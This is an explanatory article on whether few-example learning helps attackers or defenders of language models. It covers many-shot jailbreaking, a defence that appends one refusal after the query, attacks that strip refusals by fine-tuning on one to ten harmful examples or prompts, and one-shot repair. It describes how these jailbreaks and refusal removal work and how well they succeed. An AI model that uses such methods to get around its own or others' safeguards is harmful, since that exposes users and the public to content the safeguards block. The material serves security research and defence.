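# Sample efficiency in AI security: does learning from few examples help attackers or defenders more?

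## What it means to learn from few examples, and how to count them

Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A filter that recognises a new kind of fraudulent email after five examples is more sample-efficient than one that needs five thousand. The idea comes from statistics and machine learning, and it now matters in practice for computer security because large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can learn a new behaviour from a handful of examples and sometimes from one.

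Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, a behavior called refusal. An attacker can use a few examples to weaken refusal, or to build a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A defender can use a few examples to restore refusal, or to train a filter to recognize the latest jailbreak. Which side gains more from learning from few examples depends a good deal on what counts as an example.

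### Sample complexity

Sample complexity formalizes the idea of learning from few examples. Suppose a learner sees n examples drawn at random from some source, then chooses a rule for telling attacks from harmless messages. The rule has some error rate on new cases from the same source. For a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable chance δ of missing that target, the sample complexity is the smallest n at which the error rate stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If both are 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of choosing a rule that errs on fewer than 5% of new cases. Where no rule is perfect, "error" means the excess over the best available rule's error.

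A textbook case shows where such a number comes from. Suppose the learner chooses from a list of H candidate rules, one of them perfect, and takes any rule that fits all n examples. A bad rule, one with error above ε, fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and so fits all n with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). There are fewer than H bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below H·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives a sufficient number of examples:

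n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million candidate rules, the formula gives 337 examples, and for ten it gives 106, so prior knowledge that narrows the candidates substitutes for examples. If the possible rules are unrestricted, no finite number of examples is enough in general. These are worst-case guarantees, and real learners often do better. But the formula helps explain why a model already trained on much of the internet can learn from so few examples, since its earlier training has ruled out most of the candidate rules.

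Sample complexity assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. This assumption fails in security because an attacker chooses the next case and can make it unlike the last. A known type of attack altered in a way the defence has not seen is usually called an out-of-distribution variant. An adaptive attacker goes further and designs or retrains the attack against the particular defence in place. A defence with very low sample complexity on past attacks can therefore still do badly against later ones.

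### Three ways to learn from an example

The lightest way for a model to learn from few examples is in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour but not its weights (the numbers that training sets). Each worked question-and-answer example in the prompt is called a demonstration, or shot. The classic case is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3's testers typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, which raised accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA from 64.3% to 71.2%. Those tests did not establish whether the demonstrations taught the model an unfamiliar task or helped it recognise one from its training.

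Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. The change persists after the prompt is gone, but making it requires access to the weights or to a service that adjusts them. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information through fine-tuning and through the prompt, and found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly, with some exceptions. So the number of examples alone does not determine how well a model generalises. An attacker may also poison a model by slipping examples into someone else's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, it is called a backdoor.

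The third way is to leave the main model unchanged and train a guard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained one after observing a single example of each attack strategy.

### Measuring who won

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful behaviour sought. This rate depends on how successes are counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers usually compute it over goals, and that a goal can count as met if any one of many tries succeeds. In one published comparison, the new method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and its rival on one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at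 least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

They also tried plain repetition, sending each unmodified request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, while most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored below 60% on that model. The 83% is partly due to a poor test set, since many of the supposedly harmful requests were not harmful. Even so, an attack said to work from few examples should beat plain repetition before anyone credits the examples for its success.

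Then there is the judge, the person or (usually) the model that decides whether a response was harmful. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it miscounts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A 14-point gap between two defences could therefore be due to the judge's errors alone.

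Defenders also need to measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. A guard that blocks everything drives the attack success rate to zero but is useless. Most traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate disrupts many users. At one per cent, a detector wrongly flags ten thousand of every million harmless messages. A defence's attack success rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at which the defender achieved it.

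### The other budgets

"Works from one example" describes a method's use of only one resource. There are at least six others, and a method that needs few examples can still use a lot of them.

| Budget | One unit | How it drops out of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | A real attack, demonstration or labelled case that the learner starts from | This is the number in the headline |
| Queries | One input sent to a system whose response the sender can observe | Failed tries vanish from the final attack |
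| Judge feedback | One rating of a response by a person or a model | Ratings steer the search but are not "data" |
| Synthetic data | One machine-written variant of an example | A thousand variants still descend from one original |
| Benign data | One harmless input that shows a defence what to let through | Defenders often have plenty and do not count it |
| Computing time | Processor-hours for training or search | Papers list it in an appendix, if at all |
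| Elapsed time | Hours or days from first attack to working response | Laboratory tests mostly leave it out |

Suppose an attacker has one prompt that used to work on an older model. A program rewords it 600 times and sends each version to the new model, and a judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 so that the program can tell which rewordings are closer to working. The last version works. The attacker can truthfully report success from a single example, but the attack also took 600 queries and 600 judge ratings. A provider could have stopped it by limiting queries or spotting the pattern in them, even though it could do nothing about the example.

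A harmless real case has the same structure on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on one problem by reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer adjusts the weights. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. But the model answered its one problem 1,024 times per training step for well over a thousand steps, so it learned from more than a million scored answers. The researchers had also picked the problem by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them.

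Selecting the problem carefully turned out to be mostly unnecessary, since nearly every problem they tried gave a large gain by itself. Before this training, the model could already do all but the last step of the chosen problem with high probability, and for some problems much of the improvement came from fixing the format of the answers. One example was enough because the model already had most of the ability. This fits the formula above, since the list of candidates was short.

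Defenders also use data that their example counts leave out. For each attack strategy, Peng and colleagues had a language model generate 1,000 synthetic variants, a step they call proliferation, and added harmless user queries so that the guard would not simply learn to block more. Prior knowledge is harder to count. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the claim that some attackers start from zero knowledge. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware and has some idea of which changes to a file it will detect.

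### Larger models need less data, up to a point

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) on as many as 23 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models read. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that larger models reached the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, with fewer training tokens and fewer training steps. Between the smallest models and very large ones the saving was almost a hundredfold. For N parameters and D tokens they fitted

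L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

where N_c, D_c and the two exponents are constants. The loss depends on a sum of two terms, so a larger N shrinks the first and leaves room for the second to grow, which means fewer tokens for the same loss. The room runs out, however. Once the first term is close to zero, making the model bigger saves nothing more.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the basic finding, and notes that each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few per cent. But the advice to devote most of a computing budget to model size did not last, because DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that many large models had been trained on too little text for their size.

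The podcaster Dwarkesh estimates in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold. Chinchilla's formula supports this estimate. It adds a term that shrinks with the number of parameters, as N^−0.34, to one that shrinks with the amount of data, as D^−0.28. In a model that uses its computing budget optimally, the first term is about 0.82 times the second. Infinitely many parameters would eliminate the first term, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss, which allows 1.82^(1/0.28), or roughly 8.5, times less data. Dwarkesh doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and credits most of the progress to more and better data.

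Larger models can even do worse when data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) restricted models to 200 million tokens and found that, under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. With a penalty on large weights up to thirty times stronger than usual, larger models again did better. Adding ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, brought the estimated data saving to a factor of 5.17, in exchange for a great deal of computing.

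Reinforcement learning shows a similar curve. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On logarithmic axes the error falls along a straight line as data grows, and the slope k, the learning efficiency, follows

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

A model of size N_0 learns at half the maximum rate, and increasing model size beyond about 32 billion parameters brought little further gain. Repeating each problem up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new problems, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) likewise reports that, among smaller models, those with 7 billion parameters learned faster than those with 1.5 and 3 billion.

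None of these studies measures how many examples it takes to break or repair a safeguard. The number of tokens needed to train a model from scratch is less closely linked to the number of demonstrations needed to redirect a finished one than people sometimes suppose, though larger GPT-3 models did often benefit more from demonstrations. Still, anything that makes a model learn faster does so for attackers and defenders alike, since they download the same open models, use the same training algorithms and often rent the same commercial systems.

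### If both sides improve equally

That suggests testing whether harm rises or falls when both sides' need for examples falls by the same factor and everything else stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the relative advantage between attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance, and notes that harms become more likely or more damaging when it shifts toward offence. Equal improvements for both sides may still shift this balance.

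Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give a simple model in which a system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. On average, A × (1 − D/N) of the flaws the attacker found remain unfixed. They treat better tools as an increase in both sides' effort. Better sample efficiency can be treated the same way, because if each side needs half as many examples to learn, the effect is the same as doubling its supply of examples.

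Suppose there are N = 10 flaws and each side finds 2. The attacker ends up with 1.6 usable flaws. If each side finds 4 instead, the figure rises to 2.4. At 8 it falls back to 1.6, and at 10 it is zero because the defender has found every flaw. In general, multiplying the number each side finds by k raises harm only if each side started below N/(k + 1), which is a third of the flaws for a doubling and an eleventh for a tenfold improvement. A large equal improvement is therefore better for defenders than a small one, provided that the number of flaws is finite and no new ones appear.

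The proviso is demanding for language models, because it is far from clear that anyone could list all the ways to phrase an attack. The optimistic outcome also requires companies to actually invest in defence, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes, and an organisation gains nothing from a fast-learning filter that it never updates. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers get an extra return from degrading deployed defences, and this return grows as the defender invests more, so an early defensive lead can erode.

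### The order of moves

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, but real contests have many. Usually the attacker moves first, the defender observes the attack and adapts, and the attacker then tries a new one. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with spam. Filters learned to classify emails by their text, so in 2005 spammers put the text inside images. Defenders collected the images, matched new ones against them, and ran software to extract the words. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat that software, and defenders trained classifiers to recognize spam images by their appearance. Image spam declined after that, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

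A defender who learns by observation gets each example from an attack that has already happened. Suppose attackers use a new type of attack r times a day, the defence must observe d successes to learn it, and training, testing and deploying the update takes t days. Each type then succeeds d + r·t times before the defence blocks it. With 50 attacks a day, 100 examples and a three-day delay, that is 250 successes. Cutting the examples from 100 to 1 only reduces this to 151, because 150 of the successes happen during the delay.

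If both sides improve tenfold, the defence needs 10 examples and attackers produce new types ten times as often. Ten types now appear in the time that one used to take, and each succeeds 10 + 150 times, for 1,600 successes in all. Gathering examples accounts for 100 of these, the same as before, while delay accounts for 1,500 instead of 150. This sketch assumes an endless supply of new attack types and an attacker limited only by examples, which favours the attacker about as much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's finite list favours the defender. Which assumption is closer to the truth will vary from case to case.

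Speed also matters a great deal in models of conventional security. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the risk of a breach is especially sensitive to how fast defenders detect attacks relative to how fast attackers get through. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), where the defender commits first and the attacker responds, faster repair shortens the exposure even when attacking remains profitable. In one setting, making attack unprofitable cost the defender 2.58 units when it could buy faster repair as well as better detection, and 3.40 when repair speed was fixed. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

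A defender can also prepare before an attack happens. Biggio and Roli recommend what they call proactive security, which means simulating the likely attacks and preparing countermeasures before releasing the system. Simulation provides examples without harming any victims, but it requires queries, judge ratings and computing time, and it covers only the attacks the defender thought of.

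## Harmful demonstrations in the prompt against safe ones

Attackers and defenders can both put examples into a prompt. If the prompt shows an assistant answering a series of harmful questions, the model becomes more likely to answer the next one instead of refusing. The attacker invents the whole conversation and sends it as a single query.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Early versions of this attack used a few demonstrations. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used hundreds, which became possible once models could accept book-length prompts. On Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model from 2023, the attack never worked with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. In a comparison of five models, including GPT-4, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all of them give malevolent answers to a set of personality questions.

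The attack's strength grew in a regular way. Averaged over many requests, the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer after n demonstrations followed a power law:

−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets the starting point, α sets how fast the model learns from the demonstrations, and K is a floor that the value cannot go below, however many demonstrations are added. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the pattern on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Anil and colleagues found the same form on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. They took this as some evidence that the attack depends on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to remove the attack without damaging that learning.

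If K is zero, the number of demonstrations needed to lower the left-hand side to L is (C/L)^(1/α). Training the model to resist the attack, with either supervised or reinforcement learning, raised C but left α almost unchanged. The attacker then needs more demonstrations, but a long enough prompt still works. Doubling C doubles the number needed if α is 1 and quadruples it if α is 0.5.

Unlike the scaling studies in the previous section, this study measured safeguards, and in this study better sample efficiency helped the attacker. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α on many tasks, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. The formula also implies that a given increase in C protects a larger model less.

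The attacker's examples were also easy to produce. Anil and colleagues generated them with a model that had no training in harmlessness, and noted that an open model of this kind would work. The demonstrations did not have to match the target either. When the target was deception, a mix of demonstrations from all the other categories worked about as well as demonstrations of deception, though demonstrations of discrimination alone failed. An attacker can therefore succeed without any examples of the information sought. In practice, the attack was limited by prompt length and required a programming interface, because consumer chat services did not let users insert invented replies from the assistant.

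### How newer models respond

Newer models differ a good deal in how they respond to harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four open models up to 128 demonstrations. Harmful ones made Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B more likely to comply with harmful requests, but had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

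In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested ten of OpenAI's commercial models. On GPT-5.4, a handful of harmful demonstrations in ordinary question-and-answer form failed in all 50 attempts, but the same content in an unfamiliar format succeeded in 58% of attempts. A tuned version of this attack succeeded in 24% of attempts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where asking directly never worked. In a broader survey, six of the ten models resisted every attempt.

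GPT-5.4 therefore seems to resist the familiar form of the attack much better than an altered one, another example of the problem with out-of-distribution variants. But zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and a test with a handful of demonstrations is weak evidence about the effect of hundreds.

### Safe demonstrations as a defence

A defender can use the same technique by adding demonstrations in which the assistant refuses. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested both the attack and the defense in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023; journal version 2026). Ten harmful demonstrations raised the attack's success rate on Vicuna, an open chat model, from 1% to 87%.

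Wei and colleagues also give a theorem on why a model trained to refuse should need fewer safe demonstrations than harmful ones. As a simple Bayesian illustration, suppose the model treats the prompt as evidence about whether the assistant in it complies or refuses, and training has set the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of refusal. If each harmful demonstration doubles the odds of compliance, the attacker needs ten to reach roughly even odds. The defender needs few or no safe demonstrations because the odds already favour refusal. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) develops this kind of account into an alternative to the power law and tests it on many-shot jailbreaking, among other things.

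The defender's early advantage disappears as the attacker adds demonstrations. In the sketch, 32 harmful demonstrations would push the odds to about four million to one in favour of compliance, and one safe demonstration of equal strength would only halve them. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that safe demonstrations at the start of a prompt reduced the success rate of attacks with 205 harmful demonstrations only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%, though the researchers did not measure how the warnings affected the model's usefulness.

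### One refusal at the end of the prompt

A single safe demonstration can apparently be enough to counter many harmful ones if it comes last. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes SafeEnd, a defence that appends one fixed example after the user's final query. The example is a question about getting past security checks followed by a short refusal, and it is the same for every model and attack. It comes from earlier work on repairing a model's weights with one example, and the researchers describe it as optimised, so counting only one example leaves out whatever search produced it.

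The researchers first measured what the attack does inside a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the same harmful query after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. Each time they recorded the model's internal representation, a long list of numbers, at the last token and projected it onto a plane fitted to a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The query lay among the harmful prompts after one demonstration and among the harmless ones after 16. Its positions after 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations fell in order between those two.

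This drift fits the idea that the model gradually stops representing the query as harmful. It is weaker evidence that the harmful content of the demonstrations causes the drift, because Chen and colleagues report no comparison with 16 harmless demonstrations, which might also have moved the representation.

At 32 shots, attacks on undefended Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 76.7% of the time, averaged over four attack methods and two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. SafeEnd reduced the reported average to 2.8%, although the eight figures in the paper's table average 2.3%. With two defences that retrained the model, the averages were 33.3% and 30.3%. When the researchers lengthened the many-shot attack to 256 shots, its success rate against the model defended by SafeEnd stayed at about 4% or lower.

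SafeEnd's drawbacks were small. It added about 0.05 seconds per query, and Llama's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 78.1 to 77.8. Llama's rate of refusing harmless questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Qwen's rate doubled on one of these tests, from 1.6% to 3.2%.

Without a defense, the plain many-shot attack succeeds against Qwen 39.5% of the time at 32 shots in the main results, but 22.0% of the time in the test of longer prompts. In that test, the rate reaches 39.5% only at 256 shots. The size of the improvement at 32 shots is therefore uncertain for Qwen, though success under SafeEnd was low in both tests. Many-shot attacks already succeeded less often against the commercial models, so SafeEnd could reduce their success by less. On GPT-4o, it reduced success on HarmBench from 10.2% to 4.5%.

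Attack success depends on where the example goes. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B at 32 shots for the plain many-shot attack and for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation.

| Attack and test set | No safe example | Safe example at the start | In the middle | At the end, after the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
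| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

### Is reading examples a form of training?

Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence with the theory that a model reading examples is in effect training on them. On this view, N harmful demonstrations act like N steps of harmful fine-tuning, and the safe example acts like a step in the opposite direction.

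The idea of implicit fine-tuning goes back to *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), which derived it for a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a version that holds exactly for ordinary attention. Let a be the attention layer's output for a query alone, a′ its output when demonstrations come before the query, and W the weight matrix that processes this output next. Now define a change to the weights:

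ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The changed weights produce exactly the same output without the demonstrations as the original weights produce with them.

This identity shows less about learning than it might seem to, because it holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. ΔW also depends on the query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a series of changes that looks like gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. But Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additive changes can take this form with a suitable definition of error for each step. They recover gradient descent on a real task, a simple regression,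 only for simplified attention with specially chosen weights.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the identity to more realistic networks and checked it on regression problems, but not yet on large models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two kinds of learning directly in LLaMA-7B, an earlier model from Meta, and found that they changed its outputs in different ways. They also argue that the two differ because in-context learning is highly sensitive to the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a batch gives the same result in any order. They call the equivalence "an open hypothesis".

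Chen and colleagues need more than the identity. They need the demonstrations to move the query's representation Z in the direction that harmful fine-tuning would. Writing gᵢ for the gradient of the training error on demonstration i, and η for an effective step size, their formula for the shift is

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z·gᵢ

They obtain it by defining the shifted representation as the one that a small training step on the N demonstrations would produce, then keeping only the first-order term. The expansion is mathematically valid, as it would be for any smooth network and a small enough step. But they assume by definition that reading the demonstrations has the same effect as that training step, which is the point in dispute. They write in the main text that the expansion "elegantly proves" the result, but in the limitations section they more accurately call the theory an approximation.

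The formula also fits the experiments poorly. The factor 1/N turns the sum into an average, so 32 similar demonstrations should move the query no further than one does, unless η grows with N. Without that factor, the shift would grow with each demonstration, as the measured drift does. But a sum doesn't depend on order, so the safe example should still work equally well at the start and at the end. In the table, the success rate is 58.0% with the safe example at the start and 4.2% with it at the end.

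The paper's explanation of the defence also has a more basic problem. In models like Llama, a token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. SafeEnd's example comes after the query, so it can influence what the model writes next but, contrary to the paper's explanation, cannot move the query's representation back to the harmful region.

The remaining claim is that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training maps a wide range of harmful queries onto a small set of refusals, so a demonstrated refusal gives a large, concentrated gradient, while harmful demonstrations give gradients in scattered directions. They report no measurements of these gradients, and the refusal's gradient may instead be small, because a model trained to refuse already predicts the refusal, and examples that a model predicts well produce small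 gradients. Anil and colleagues saw something similar in models they had fine-tuned against their attack, where extra benign demonstrations no longer made benign answers more likely.

Perhaps the claim is still defensible if the order of the demonstrations matters. After dozens of harmful demonstrations, the model no longer predicts a refusal, so a refusal at that point might produce a large correction that it would not produce at the start of the prompt. This would explain the effect of position, but it differs from the paper's argument and would need its own test.

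The measured success rates do not depend on the theory, so none of this undermines them. But they suggest that SafeEnd may work for some other reason. It reduced attack success to zero against Crescendo and another conversational attack on all four models in the main test, but left about 4% against the many-shot attacks the theory was meant to explain.

### The advantage of the last word

A simpler explanation is that models give more weight to later parts of the prompt. Dai and Patel rearranged the same 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations and found that compliance was highest when the harmful ones came immediately before the query. Compared with putting them first, this raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Putting them in the middle was about as ineffective as putting them first, so compliance depended on whether any harmful demonstrations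 were close to the query.

Recency helps whichever side writes last, which on a hosted service is normally the defender. The provider receives the user's complete text and can add one safe example at the end before the model starts to answer. An attacker who sends 256 demonstrations instead of 32 gains very little and still cannot put any of them after the provider's example. The defender loses this advantage if attackers run an open model on their own computers, since they can leave the example out.

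It is less clear whether the closing text has to be a demonstration. The warnings that reduced attack success to 2% for Anil and colleagues also came partly after the user's text, and Chen and colleagues did not include them in their comparison. If a plain closing warning works as well, the result depends more on the text's position than on learning from one example.

Chen and colleagues also did not test an attack adapted to SafeEnd. Their four attacks all existed before it. One adjusts to the model's replies during a conversation, but none was designed to get around a fixed refusal placed after the query. They list more adaptive adversaries as future work. Wei and colleagues did try adaptive attacks on their own defence, and earlier work gives reason to worry about such attacks. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues,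 2024) describes an optimised few-shot attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time on two Llama models, and mostly more than 95%, even with strong defences in place. The figure of about 4% therefore applies to attackers who do not know about the defence. Attackers could easily study SafeEnd, because its fixed example is public and the same everywhere.

### Mixed demonstrations and system prompts

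Real prompts often contain harmless examples as well, and these turn out to matter. Dai and Patel asked whether a model that sees an assistant helping with ordinary requests becomes more willing to help with harmful ones. They held the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, added benign ones before them, and fitted the following model of compliance with a harmful query:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

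Here N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, and β₂ is negative if benign demonstrations weaken the attack and positive if they strengthen it. The estimates were −0.18 for Llama and −0.20 for Gemma, so 32 benign demonstrations cut the odds of compliance roughly in half. OLMo showed no clear effect. For GPT-OSS-20B the estimate was +0.03, which raises the odds by about 12%, from a low starting point. An attacker who hides harmful demonstrations among harmless ones therefore weakens the attack on some models, but defenders cannot rely on this effect.

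Training seems to determine whether benign demonstrations make a harmful answer more or less likely. An early version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good answers, had a β₂ of +0.09, so 32 benign demonstrations raised the odds of a harmful answer by nearly 40%. The effect disappeared after the next stage, preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Dai and Patel could compare stages only for OLMo, because most developers do not release the intermediate versions.

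They also found that a model can learn from a prompt and still refuse. When every demonstrated answer opened with the same neutral label, Llama copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals. This is mildly encouraging, given the earlier worry that blocking many-shot jailbreaking would always damage in-context learning as a whole.

Demonstrations can also interfere with an existing defence. Many providers begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not write. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested demonstrations combined with two kinds of defensive system prompt against six jailbreaks on several models. When the system prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, demonstrations raised the share of safe responses by 2.0% on average and 4.5%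 at most. When it gave the model the task of producing safe responses, demonstrations lowered that share by 6.6% on average and 21.2% at most. The negative effect was larger in models that reason at length before answering.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to diluted attention. If the instructions are L₀ tokens long and the demonstrations L_F, the instructions' share of the model's attention falls to roughly L₀/(L₀ + L_F). With 50 tokens of instructions and 450 of demonstrations, that is a tenth. They argue that demonstrations make up for this in role prompts by reinforcing the role. But the dilution formula depends only on length, which affects both kinds of prompt equally, so most of the explanation depends on this reinforcement and on the assumption that examples of safe behaviour do not reinforce a task in the same way. A provider that relies on a task-style system prompt could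 therefore make its model less safe by adding examples meant to protect it.

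## Removing and restoring refusal by fine-tuning

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals instead of working around them in every prompt. The model then answers plainly worded harmful questions.

### From ten harmful examples to one prompt

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove refusals from one of its GPT models with ten examples of harmful questions and answers. The fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. They also found that training on ordinary harmless data weakened refusal, though less.

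The number of examples needed varies with the model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 13 harmful examples, each covering a different kind of harm, were enough to make three open models much less safe. A fourth, Google's Gemma 2, resisted five of the six training methods the researchers tried, even with hundreds of examples.

In *GRP-Obliteration*, a Microsoft team (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) reduced the number of training examples needed to one. They trained 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single harmful request, with no answer attached. The request was fairly mild, but the models then complied with many other kinds of harmful request. On Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of such requests, the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rose from 13% to 93%. The models' general abilities typically stayed within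 a few per cent of their original level.

The method uses group relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Developers normally use it to make a model more helpful and better behaved, but here the judge gave higher scores to answers that carried out the harmful request.

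### What the single prompt leaves out

The attacker supplies one prompt, the model answers it many times, and GPT-4.1, a strong commercial model, acts as a judge, scoring every answer to pick out the useful ones. In the 2023 attack, somebody had to write a harmful answer for each of the ten examples. The drop from ten examples to one is therefore partly a change in what is counted, because judge feedback and computing time have replaced written answers. The mathematics model trained on one problem also needed feedback and computing time that the example count leaves out.

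There is also a gain in sample efficiency. Russinovich and colleagues repeatedly halved the number of training prompts for three models and found that the attack still worked with a single prompt. They scored the attack on all 15 models by multiplying its success rate by the share of general ability the model kept. This score averaged 81% with a full set of prompts and 79% with one. An older technique, which deletes a "refusal direction" from the model's internal activity without any training, averaged 69% and requires labelled harmful prompts.

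More prompts helped on some tests. On StrongREJECT, GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate rose from zero to 46% after training on one prompt and to 61% with the full set. Training on one prompt stopped the model from refusing most requests, but the 93% on Sorry-Bench probably overstates how much useful help an attacker would get.

### One refusal to repair the damage

Defenders can also restore refusals with a single example. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) took models that had lost their refusals and trained them briefly on one harmful question followed by a short refusal. This took about a minute of processor time on Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues later placed the same kind of example at the end of the prompt in SafeEnd.

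The table gives attack success rates before tampering, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after the repair.

| Model | Original | After tampering | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (repaired with ten examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

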